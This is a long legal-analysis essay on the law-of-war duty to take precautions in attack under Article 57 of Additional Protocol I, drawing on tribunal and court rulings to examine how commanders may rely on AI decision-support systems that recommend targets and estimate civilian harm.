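# The legal duty of precaution when AI systems recommend attacks and other consequential actions

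## What does the law of war require before an attack, and where do machine recommendations enter?

Precautions in attack are the steps that the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires an attacker to take before and during an attack to spare civilians. An attack that kills civilians can still be lawful. But the law forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks expected to cause them excessive harm, and it requires attackers to check, plan and, if necessary, stop. The fullest written statement of these duties is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949.

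When delegates wrote the article, people did all the work it describes. Armed forces now also use software that proposes targets, estimates the harm from a strike and suggests how to carry it out, often faster than anyone can check. The question is what the duty requires of the people who receive these recommendations. Civil law imposes a related duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. A similar question arises there when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision) advise people or act for them.

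### The duties, one by one

Attackers had to warn civilians of a bombardment long before any treaty listed the other precautions they had to take. Quéguiner's *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) traces the general duty before 1977 to custom and broad readings of older conventions. Quéguiner wrote as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to protect and assist people in armed conflict. In *Considering the Principle of Precautions* (2017), Neuman, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department speaking in a personal capacity, counts seven duties in Article 57.

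The article first requires armed forces to take constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects. "Military operations" is broader than "attacks" and includes troop movements, manoeuvres and retreats. Quéguiner cites that breadth in rejecting a common view that the paragraph is a preamble with no force of its own. Neuman reads it as requiring commanders to keep civilians in mind and reduce harm where they can, without putting civilians ahead of reasonable military requirements. On either reading, the care required increases with the risk to civilians. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains this relationship between risk and care.

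Those who plan or decide upon an attack must then do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, though lawyers dispute how much that demands. Neuman's standard is the reasonable certainty of a reasonable commander; absolute certainty is not required. The age of the evidence also matters. Intelligence about a bunker that took years to build may stay accurate for months, but a report that a senior fighter was in a certain house several days ago needs to be checked again.

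According to Quéguiner, an army doesn't have to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must at least use the most effective means reasonably available to it, and bombing on mere suspicion is unlawful. One of Quéguiner's examples has become more relevant with time. In Iraq in 2003, US forces reportedly traced satellite phones to find enemy leaders and attacked without firm knowledge of whom they were hitting. Tracing a phone shows where the phone is, but someone other than the target may be carrying it.

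Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must also presume that objects normally in civilian use, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used for military action.

Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. During the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs dropped too early or too late would fall in the river rather than on housing. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries at hours when the workers were away. Neuman gives the example of a delayed fuse, which makes a bomb burst milliseconds after impact and so throw fewer fragments. Quéguiner concludes that states don't have to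 buy precision weapons, but that those that have them must use them wherever practically possible. Neuman allows commanders more discretion, including to save scarce precision munitions for later in a long war.

Planners must also refrain from any attack that would break the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), which prohibits, as indiscriminate, an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. The law judges attackers on what they could expect when they decided, not on the toll that followed, and the text sets no ratio or number. Neuman would teach precautions before proportionality, because planners cannot know the expected harm until they have chosen the weapon, the hour and the angle. The structure of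 Article 57 also implies that a proportionate strike can still be unlawful if the attacker skipped a feasible step that would have spared someone.

Even after an attack is ordered, attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. According to NATO, a pilot in its 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia noticed a church near a radar site after launching the attack and steered the weapon into the woods. Some commentators argue that a tank driver in a large coordinated operation cannot redo the proportionality assessment, because destroying one bridge may have little military value unless other units destroy the rest. Quéguiner accepts this reasoning but argues that a driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least pause, to let them leave or to ask for confirmation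 of the order.

Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. This exception matters more in air war, where success often depends on surprise, than it did in the sieges for which the rule was first developed. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that can cut transmission lines far from any town instead of bombing a telephone exchange.

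### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both have used AI in targeting or are building it into their weapons, so the law that binds them matters here.

That law is custom, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding, whether or not they have joined a treaty on the subject. In 2005 the ICRC published a study that sets out 161 customary rules of war. Milanovic and Sivakumaran recount in *Assessing the Authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* that the work took almost ten years, on a mandate from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The ICRC's legal casebook matches Article 57 to the study's Rules 15 to 21. The study is evidence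 of custom and does not itself bind anyone. Neuman accepts that custom requires certain precautions even of Israel and the United States, but adds that states disagree about how closely the customary duties match the treaty's wording.

The US position on cases of doubt has moved towards the treaty. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual on the presumption of civilian status and on feasible steps to verify targets, as the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) records. Under the revision, US personnel presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. In August 2026 the department told Congress that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", but Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings*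 (2026) disputes that.

### Who must take the precautions

The duties to verify, to choose means carefully and to refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland made a reservation limiting the obligations in Article 57(2) to commanding officers at battalion level and above. Neuman sees no reason to read such a limit into the text. The duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution, and that may be a soldier on the ground. The text does not specify who must cancel an attack, and Quéguiner takes this duty to apply to everyone who carries one out.

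People who decide on attacks seldom see the target, so they rely on intelligence and reconnaissance services. Quéguiner finds a separate level of liability for each link in this chain. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information. A commander who receives reliable information is responsible for a wrong decision made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. The state is also responsible under international law for a breach of the precautionary rules.

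A program that supplies one of those links does not become one of "those who plan or decide". The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that machines may carry out technical tasks, but the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use them. Those humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and they remain accountable for that determination. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, from June 2026, repeats the point, and Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon or technology should put hostilities beyond human control. States have taken a similar position on responsibility. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm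 International Peace Research Institute, cites UN expert talks in 2019 and a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 for the principle that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine.

That leaves open how far the responsible people may rely on one. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets commanders use automated tools in reaching their judgements, but only within limits. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. The wording gives them some support, since the article never mentions human judgement. But it places its duties on "those who" plan or decide, and a court cannot try a program, nor can an army discipline one.

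### One target through the targeting cycle

The ICRC describes an AI decision-support system as a computerised tool that brings together sources such as satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals, and presents analyses, recommendations or predictions to a decision-maker. According to Blanchard and Bruun, such tools can describe, by flagging relevant information; predict, for instance by forecasting enemy movements; or prescribe, by nominating a target or a course of action. One system may do any or all of these. Earlier military decision-support software included expert systems that ran on formal rules. Current concern is about machine learning and large language models, which can combine many kinds of data and whose workings a user may be unable to trace.

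Armed forces organise attacks in a targeting cycle. Doctrines differ, but Blanchard and Bruun condense them into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and forces return to earlier ones. Suppose an army wants to disrupt enemy command in a district and suspects that a house there serves as a headquarters.

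Software probably has little direct part in setting that objective, though wargames may shape it. Software does far more in the second phase. One program finds the house by combining imagery and phone data. Another compares the occupants' daily movements with those of suspected fighters and classifies the occupants as likely fighters. The house goes on a list, which software may rank, and the ranking influences what analysts examine. The duty to verify and the presumption of civilian status already apply at this stage. A shopkeeper or a relative may share a fighter's routine, so a similar routine is only a reason to investigate someone further.

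The planners now need a weapon and an estimate of harm. Software can match a munition to the building, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot for this, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. Some armed forces also use software to help predict how many civilians a strike would kill or injure, and their commanders use the estimate as one source of information when they judge proportionality. The ICRC acknowledges that such tools may reduce civilian harm, for example by pointing to a less destructive weapon. But their errors also affect the legal judgement. If the program misses a family on the upper floor, a commander who relies on it will judge proportionality without counting them.

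During the mission, software can locate a target again and follow it. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given location. Other tools compare courses of action or show which weapon is available. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies mainly at this stage, and it depends on someone noticing changes, such as children coming home. After the strike, software can help assess the damage.

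Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to the assumption that such tools are benign because they merely assist. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of them since October 2023, they argue that the software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The ICRC warns that when several systems feed a single process, an error in one can cascade. In the example, a wrong label on the house could affect its rank on the list, the choice of bomb and the count of civilians inside. The commander would then see several outputs that agree but all rest on the same mistake.

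### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It need not involve AI; some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system gives a person its output, and the person makes the decision. If an autonomous weapon produces a false positive, wrongly marking a civilian as a lawful target, it attacks unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system kills nobody until a person believes it and acts on it, and the precautions in Article 57 must be taken before that person acts.

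The line is less firm than the definitions suggest. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one in the US debate can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A single machine can also fall on both sides of the line. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself.

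A system that recommends targets can become what Blanchard and Bruun call a de facto autonomous weapon without anyone switching it to an autonomous mode. This can happen when human approval becomes nominal, either because recommendations arrive too fast to examine or because operators trust the machine over other evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun point to the Gospel, a system that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets. Humans formally authorise the strikes, but the system is reportedly built for rapid recommendations with little to slow the step from proposal to attack, and without well-designed controls it could become automated in practice. The ICRC calls a person who approves attacks in this way a "human rubber stamp". In law, that person has still decided upon an attack and must still do everything feasible to verify the target.

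## What have courts and tribunals accepted or condemned?

Few courts have decided a case on precautions in attack alone. Additional Protocol I does not include carelessness in checking a target among the breaches that states must prosecute as crimes. Criminal courts therefore consider a failure to take precautions mostly as evidence of something worse, such as an intention to hit civilians. The leading decisions concern attacks between 1944 and 2009, and none involves an AI recommendation. The closest is a ruling on a 1998 air raid in which two aiming computers may have held the same wrong data.

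How much a ruling proves depends on which kind of body gave it. A criminal court decides whether one person is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and for attacks on civilians it requires intention or at least recklessness. A claims commission decides whether a state broke a rule, using a lower standard of proof and without requiring a guilty mind. A human-rights court decides whether the state did enough to protect life, and it can examine the planning of an operation as well as the shooting. So a careless strike may make a state liable even where no court could convict the commander.

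### The reasonable commander

In June 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that attackers must take reasonable care not to bomb nearby civilians. The League of Nations took a similar position that year. These statements gave lawyers a standard of care but did not settle whose view of the facts a court should use.

In 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on a charge over the destruction of Finnmark, in northern Norway. Rendulic had ordered his retreating troops to lay waste to the region in 1944 to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges accepted that the destruction may well have been unnecessary in hindsight, but found that the situation as it appeared at the time could have led a commander to honestly think it necessary.

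Later law requires more than an honest belief. When Germany ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that anyone judging a decision must use all the information available at the time, not hindsight. Switzerland, Italy, Canada, Australia and several others made similar declarations, and no party objected. The test in Canada's 1992 manual on the law of armed conflict is what a reasonable person would have done, allowing for the urgent and difficult circumstances in which commanders usually decide.

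The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) drew on these statements in the trial of Stanislav Galić. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, and the trial judges convicted him in December 2003, according to the appeal judgment (ICTY, 2006). He was charged over a long campaign of sniping and shelling. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the trial judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected.

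This test protects a commander misled by intelligence that seemed good, but not one who had a drone feed showing children in the courtyard and looked only at a screen that rated the house a likely headquarters. The information available includes the software's recommendation, the warnings that came with it, and any other sources the commander could consult. Whether a commander can reasonably adopt a program's forecast of harm is a separate question.

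The Galić judges also considered cases where an attacker is unsure whether someone is a combatant. The attacker must not fire when it is unreasonable, on the information at hand, to believe that the person is one. At trial, though, the prosecution must prove that no reasonable person could have believed it, so doubt at that stage favours the accused. A soldier who shoots on a weak identification may well have broken the law of war and still be acquitted.

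The phrase "reasonable military commander" appears in an earlier document, the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), written by a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee thought that a human-rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to civilian harm and military advantage, and that commanders from different armies would also disagree in close cases. It still chose the commander's judgement as the standard, expecting reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

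### The bombs on the Ayder School

On 5 June 1998, in the first weeks of the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrea sent four aircraft to Mekele in northern Ethiopia. The city's airport housed military aircraft. The first plane carried no bombs and strafed the airport. The second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about 5 p.m. the third dropped two cluster bombs on the Ayder School and its neighbourhood, seven kilometres from the airport on the other side of town. An hour later the fourth hit the same neighbourhood. According to Ethiopia, the bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

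A peace agreement in 2000 set up the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission to decide the two states' claims against each other. The commission ruled on the raid in its *Partial Award, Central Front, Ethiopia's Claim 2* (2004). Ethiopia argued that two pilots could hardly have hit the same wrong place by accident, so Eritrea must have aimed at it. Eritrea admitted one strike, which it called a mistake, and said its crews had set the two aircraft's computers for different targets. These computers released the bombs at the right moment once the pilot had lined up the target on a cockpit display and pressed a switch.

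The commissioners found that there had been two strikes, but they didn't believe that Eritrea had meant to bomb civilians. Eritrea had few aircraft and every reason to use them against Ethiopia's stronger air force, and it had nothing to gain from starting an exchange of attacks on towns. The commissioners acknowledged that two such errors in a row were very unlikely. But they thought someone might have loaded both computers with the same inaccurate data in the confusion of the day, or the third pilot might have released too early to avoid anti-aircraft fire and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke.

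The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission never determined which it was, but it still ruled against Eritrea. Applying Article 57, it did not object to Eritrea's choice of target or weapon. It accepted that Eritrea had to use inexperienced pilots and ground crew, because Eritrea had very few experienced ones and the law requires only feasible precautions. The commission noted that Eritrea had told its pilots to approach with the sun behind them, which took them over densely populated districts, but it did not fault the route.

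The commissioners did fault the way Eritrea carried out the raid and what it did afterwards. Two of three bomb runs had come nowhere near their intended targets, which they thought clearly indicated "a lack of essential care". The deputy commander of the air force then questioned only the third pilot, who was on a first mission and reported hitting the target. Nobody inspected either aircraft or its computer, and the commissioners received no evidence of any change in training or doctrine. Eritrea refused to name the pilots. It had all the information that could have explained the error but did not produce it, so the commissioners drew adverse inferences and held Eritrea liable for the deaths, injuries and damage.

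This is one of the rare findings of liability solely for failing to take feasible precautions. It suggests that a state could be liable for a software error without anyone proving what the error was, particularly if the state never examined the software. The Commission found liability even though it required clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. It also applied Article 57 as customary law, so its reasoning is relevant to states outside the treaty.

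The award has weaknesses as a precedent. Neither side disputed that the main rules on attacks were customary, so neither argued the point. The commissioners never named the precaution that Eritrea should have taken. They inferred carelessness largely from the result, which is uncomfortably close to hindsight. The best defence of their reasoning is that two large misses in three runs are evidence of how a force prepared, and Eritrea offered nothing to rebut that evidence.

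The ICRC casebook page *Eritrea’s Claims 1, 3, 5, 9–13, 14, 21, 25 & 26* reprints parts of a 2005 award on Ethiopian bombing. Ethiopian aircraft had attacked a reservoir that supplied the city of Assab. Ethiopia said it believed certain Eritrean units drew their water there. The commissioners had no doubt that the Ethiopian government knew the city depended on the reservoir, and they found a violation even though the attack did no lasting damage and nobody lost any water. They considered what the government knew, regardless of what the aircrews had been told. By the same reasoning, a state could find it hard to rely on a program's label for a building if another of its offices had the correct one.

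In the same award, a majority upheld the bombing of a power station that was not yet fully operational, because an object's intended future use can make it a military objective. A forecast can therefore help to justify an attack, though this one rested on solid facts. Construction was complete, much of the transmission equipment was in place, and an Eritrean electricity official had described the old plant it would replace as "on its last legs".

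### The 200-metre margin

A court has to know how far shells normally land from their targets before it can decide whether they missed by accident. This question decided the case of Ante Gotovina, the Croatian general whose artillery shelled Knin and three other towns on 4 and 5 August 1995. The shelling was part of Operation Storm, an offensive to retake the Krajina region from rebel Serbs.

The ICTY's trial chamber (2011) heard three estimates of artillery accuracy. A Dutch artillery expert testified that a 155-millimetre shell fired from 14.5 kilometres could vary by up to 55 metres in range because of internal factors, and by a further 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind or air temperature. Gotovina's chief of artillery said the army's 130-millimetre guns had an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance when fired from 26 kilometres. An officer who had served with the UN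 in Knin considered a first shot within 400 metres of the target acceptable.

The judges treated any projectile that landed within 200 metres of an identified target as aimed at that target. At least 50 had landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest target, in areas spread around Knin. The judges thought these were too many and too far away to be errors. They concluded that the army had treated the town itself as a target, and they convicted Gotovina and a second commander.

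No witness had suggested a 200-metre margin. In November 2012 the appeal judges held unanimously, as the ICTY announced in court, that the trial judges had erred in deriving it. The ICTY's appeals chamber (2012) gave several reasons. The Dutch expert's figures came from a different gun at a much shorter range. The trial judges had discounted the 400-metre estimate partly because the officer didn't explain how it allowed for factors such as wind, but they made no such allowance themselves. They used the same margin for all four towns, although the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres. They also used it for rocket launchers, which witnesses agreed were less precise than the guns.

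Three of the five appeal judges went further, finding that without a reliable margin they could not rule out that the gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. Some shells might have been meant for military vehicles moving through Knin. The defence had calculated that a 400-metre margin would leave only 13 impacts unexplained, and the prosecution did not rebut this. The majority found the remaining evidence too weak and reversed every conviction, with two judges dissenting.

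The appeal judges expressly took no position on when weapons with a given margin of error would be lawful, so the acquittal doesn't mean that an army may use guns that miss by 400 metres in a town. The trial judges had noted that if inaccuracy had explained impacts 700 metres from a target, they would have had to ask whether an army could use such weapons against specific targets in a town at all.

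The unanimous part of the ruling matters most for anyone relying on software. An error rate has to come from evidence, and it holds only for the conditions that the evidence covers. For example, a developer's figure for how often a program correctly identifies vehicles in desert imagery may mean little in a crowded city. At trial, the gap in the evidence helped the accused because the judges were deciding what the prosecution had proved. Before an attack, however, the attacker has the duty to verify, so missing evidence counts against the attacker.

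### How much harm counts

Appeal judges faulted two of the tribunal's findings of disproportionate harm. One also came from the Gotovina trial. Croatian gunners had fired twelve shells from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment building where the Krajina Serb leader Milan Martić lived. Gotovina's chief of artillery accepted that the chance of hitting Martić was very slight and said the aim was to harass him. The trial judges found the risk to civilians excessive.

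The appeal majority did not decide whether the trial judges were right. It gave their finding little weight because they had made no concrete assessment of the military advantage and no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. The first criticism is a fair warning to any force whose records contain a predicted number of deaths but nothing specific about what the strike was supposed to achieve. The second is odd, since the rule concerns the harm expected before an attack rather than the harm that results.

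The other finding concerned the Old Bridge at Mostar, in Bosnia, which collapsed in November 1993 after shelling by a Bosnian Croat tank. In the case of Jadranko Prlić and five other Bosnian Croat leaders, the trial judges held in 2013 that the bridge was a military target because the opposing army used it. But they found the harm from its loss disproportionate, because it cut off Muslim residents on one bank of the river and had a severe psychological effect on them. In 2017 a majority of the appeal judges reversed the resulting conviction for wanton destruction, reasoning that destroying the bridge had offered a definite military advantage and so could not be wanton. That left it unclear how far isolation and lost supplies count in the proportionality assessment. A program that estimates only deaths from blast and fragments would leave them out.

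Another question is whether to judge strikes singly or together. The ICTY's Kupreškić judgment of January 2000 concerned the massacre of Muslim villagers at Ahmići in central Bosnia. The judges remarked that Articles 57 and 58 leave attackers wide discretion. But they suggested that repeated attacks, each in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, might together break international law if they put civilians at excessive risk. The convictions did not depend on this suggestion, since the attack on Ahmići was deliberate. The ICTY committee on the NATO bombing called the suggestion progressive and somewhat ambiguous, and said that lawful attacks cannot become a crime merely because there are many of them. The committee read the passage as calling for an overall comparison of civilian victims with the campaign's goals.

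The committee's objection is sound for attacks that are in fact lawful, but it helps less when nobody knows which attacks are lawful. If a program proposes hundreds of targets and a known share are false positives, its users can expect to kill civilians by mistake, even though each approval looks reasonable on its own. No tribunal has had to decide how Article 57 applies to this situation.

### When the intelligence is wrong

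NATO flew more than 10,000 strike sorties in its 1999 bombing campaign, and about 500 civilians died. The committee that reviewed the campaign advised the prosecutor on whether to open a criminal investigation. It was not a court and, according to CBS News (2000), did not interview those who directed or carried out the bombing. It recommended no investigation of any incident.

The ICTY committee called the duty to verify targets high but not absolute. It said a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about possible targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. Commanders and aircrew keep some discretion over which resources to use. The committee added that these efforts should not necessarily be judged by a single incident. If precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does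 not necessarily make them inadequate.

An army defending an AI system with a low error rate would probably cite that passage to help show that the system as a whole was adequate. The passage would not excuse someone who ignored signs that a particular target was wrong, and in the Mekele case two bomb runs on one afternoon were enough to establish a breach.

Two of the incidents show how people misread targets under pressure. On 12 April 1999 an aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia just as a passenger train reached it, and at least ten people died. NATO's supreme commander, Wesley Clark, said the pilot had been concentrating on the aim point on a screen about five inches wide and saw the train less than a second before impact. A German analyst, Ekkehard Wenz, argued from the video that the crew had longer, but the committee found that even on his figures they had under seven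 or eight seconds. The train had slid forward to the other end of the bridge, where smoke hid it, when the crew came back and dropped a second bomb there. The committee could not agree on whether the second attack was reckless.

Two days later, pilots saw villages burning in sequence near Djakovica in Kosovo and concluded that Serbian forces were moving from one to the next. One pilot spotted dark green vehicles near the most recent fire, took them for troop carriers and bombed them. Other aircraft joined the attack using coordinates the pilot had passed on. The first inference was plausible, but each later crew took it as a starting point. The attacks killed some 70 to 75 people, and both convoys hit included civilian vehicles.

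The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens, is the closest case to a bad target recommendation. The CIA proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. It had located the headquarters from maps and a street address, using a method unsuited to precise targeting. Officials then checked the target against databases that did not show the embassy's correct location, and no later reviewer caught either mistake.

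The committee concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. It did not assign responsibility to those officials. That may be defensible in a criminal inquiry, since nobody seems to have known the truth, but it leaves everyone who relied on the recommendation with the same excuse.

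The European Court of Human Rights had found a way around that problem in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), a case that did not arise from armed conflict. In March 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. The soldiers had been told that the three had a car bomb in place and could set it off by pressing a button. In fact the car held no bomb, and none of the three had a detonator. The Court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed the briefing and had good reason to, so it did not fault them for firing.

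The court nevertheless found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. They had also presented working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties, which made the use of lethal force almost unavoidable. A targeting display would have the same fault if it showed a 70 per cent likelihood as a red marker with no sign of the uncertainty.

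The peacetime rule is stricter than the law of war, under which soldiers may usually attack enemy fighters without trying to arrest them first. But the Court has also used the language of precautions for operations against armed groups. In *Ergi v Turkey* (1998), which the ICTY cited in *Galić*, a woman died in the doorway of her home during a supposed ambush. The Court said that a state may be responsible if its forces fail to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to conduct such an operation. As in *McCann*, a court can therefore examine the planners' conduct even when the person who fired did nothing wrong.

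### What a state must be able to show

In June 2007, during fighting with the Taliban around Chora in southern Afghanistan, Dutch forces bombed a walled farm compound at night. Relatives of those killed sued the Dutch state, which argued that Taliban fighters had been using the compound. In November 2022 the Hague District Court found the bombing unlawful because the state had not substantiated this claim. About fifteen hours had passed since anyone had fired from the compound, and the state could not adequately explain what later information had made it a military target.

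The defence failed because the state could not reconstruct its reasons fifteen years later. A force that uses AI could store far more than the Dutch did, including every input and every version of a recommendation, or it could store only a score. A record that a program had rated the compound 0.9 would probably not have satisfied the court unless someone could also explain what the rating was based on and how old the data were.

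Israel's Supreme Court had set out conditions of this kind in December 2006, in its ruling on the policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. It refused to declare such killings always lawful or always unlawful. Under the ruling, the army needs well-founded information about the person's identity and activities, and must verify it carefully where there is doubt. It may not kill a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. Expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. A thorough and independent investigation must follow each attack and examine how accurately the army identified the target.

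The judges said they would ask whether a reasonable military commander could have made the decision, rather than decide in the commander's place. Because they were reviewing a policy, they did not apply the conditions to a particular strike. The investigation they demanded is still close to what the claims commissioners had found missing after Mekele. For a recommendation system, such an investigation is also the main way to discover false positives.

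A court can accept an investigation that leaves the precautions largely unexamined. On the night of 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and the tankers got stuck on a sandbank. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, had infrared video from aircraft and an informant who said that only insurgents were present. Klein's staff checked this with the informant at least seven times, which shows diligence but adds little if the informant is wrong. US aircraft then bombed the tankers on Klein's order, killing dozens of people, including two sons of Abdul Hanan.

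German prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010 because Klein had been convinced that no civilians were there and so lacked the necessary intent. In *Hanan v Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that the investigation met the state's obligations, but did not rule on whether the strike itself was lawful. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had come closer to doing so in 2016, when it rejected a compensation claim. It held that German state-liability law did not cover military operations abroad, and added that Klein had in any event used the sources of information available. The American pilots had offered to fly low over the tankers before striking, which might have scattered the people around them, but Klein declined.

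## When is a precaution feasible, and can software become one?

Most arguments about a missed check depend on what "feasible" means in Article 57. Delegates chose the word because they thought a stricter standard would be impossible to meet.

In 1973 the ICRC offered governments two versions of the duty to verify. Planners would either "ensure" that targets were duly identified as military objectives or take "all reasonable steps" to ensure it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that Britain preferred the second version at the diplomatic conference, because "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation, which it considered unrealistic. Belgium argued that precautions were a duty to use proper means, not to achieve a result. The delegates compromised on "feasible", so an attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target and still bombs the wrong house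 has not broken this rule. The ICRC had wanted flexible wording that each party could make more precise for its own forces, but Afghanistan regretted that commanders in the field got so little guidance.

States defined "feasible" later, in declarations they made when joining the treaty. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reprints these in its database of laws and treaties. Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain defined it as "practicable or practically possible", counting both humanitarian and military considerations, and this is now the usual definition. Belgium said that military considerations count "as much as humanitarian ones". Algeria referred to the information and means available at the time. The Swiss foreign ministry's official list, *Réserves et déclarations*, shows that Algeria's declaration also quotes the treaty's French text, which has "tout ce qui est pratiquement possible"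 (everything that is practically possible) where the English has "everything feasible".

### How much military cost counts

The usual definition lists humanitarian and military considerations but gives no method for weighing them. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. The benefit is the number of civilians it would save from death or injury. The disadvantage may be delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or a lower chance of hitting the target.

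Wolf acknowledges that this makes the rule unusual. On this reading, a state can cite military disadvantage as a reason for skipping a check, although it can't cite it as a reason for deliberately bombing a civilian's house. Even without the check, the attack must meet the minimum standards of distinction (attacking only lawful targets) and proportionality. Wolf also says that planners need not use the proportionality rule's test of excessive harm when they compare a check's benefit with its military disadvantage. They only have to decide which is greater.

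The French wording suggests a stricter reading, in which cost matters only when it makes a measure impracticable. Quéguiner's demand for the most effective means reasonably available supports this reading. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty goes further and tells planners to ask for more information if they have even slight doubt about a target. According to Sari, many lawyers reject that standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

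Other readings give the commander more discretion. Britain declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement about this duty. New Zealand's military manual tells commanders to consider how complete and reliable their information is, what reconnaissance is available and how much risk their forces would face to learn more. None of these texts requires a commander to show by calculation that the benefits of a decision outweighed its drawbacks.

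In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) expects AI to make armies rely more on calculation, because programs need numbers. In Vestner's example, a force might treat a precaution as unfeasible if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicts starkly with military constraints.

### One more hour of surveillance

Suppose planners suspect that a house is an enemy headquarters. They expect the enemy to use it for weeks, so the strike can wait, and a drone could watch the house for another hour. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the house is an ordinary home with six people inside, and that the extra hour would reveal such a mistake half the time. On average, the hour would save 0.3 civilian lives.

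If the drone isn't needed elsewhere, the force loses almost nothing by taking the hour, and both Wolf's reading and the stricter one require it. Even a commander with wide discretion would struggle to explain what the force gained by striking at once. If a patrol under fire needs the drone, the planners can still wait until it comes back.

The readings differ when every hour of drone time has a competing use, such as mapping roads for a convoy. The stricter reading requires planners to watch the house unless doing so is impracticable, and a merely useful alternative doesn't make it impracticable. Wolf would compare the value of the map with 0.3 lives, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. A more deferential reading would accept either choice if a reasonable commander could make it.

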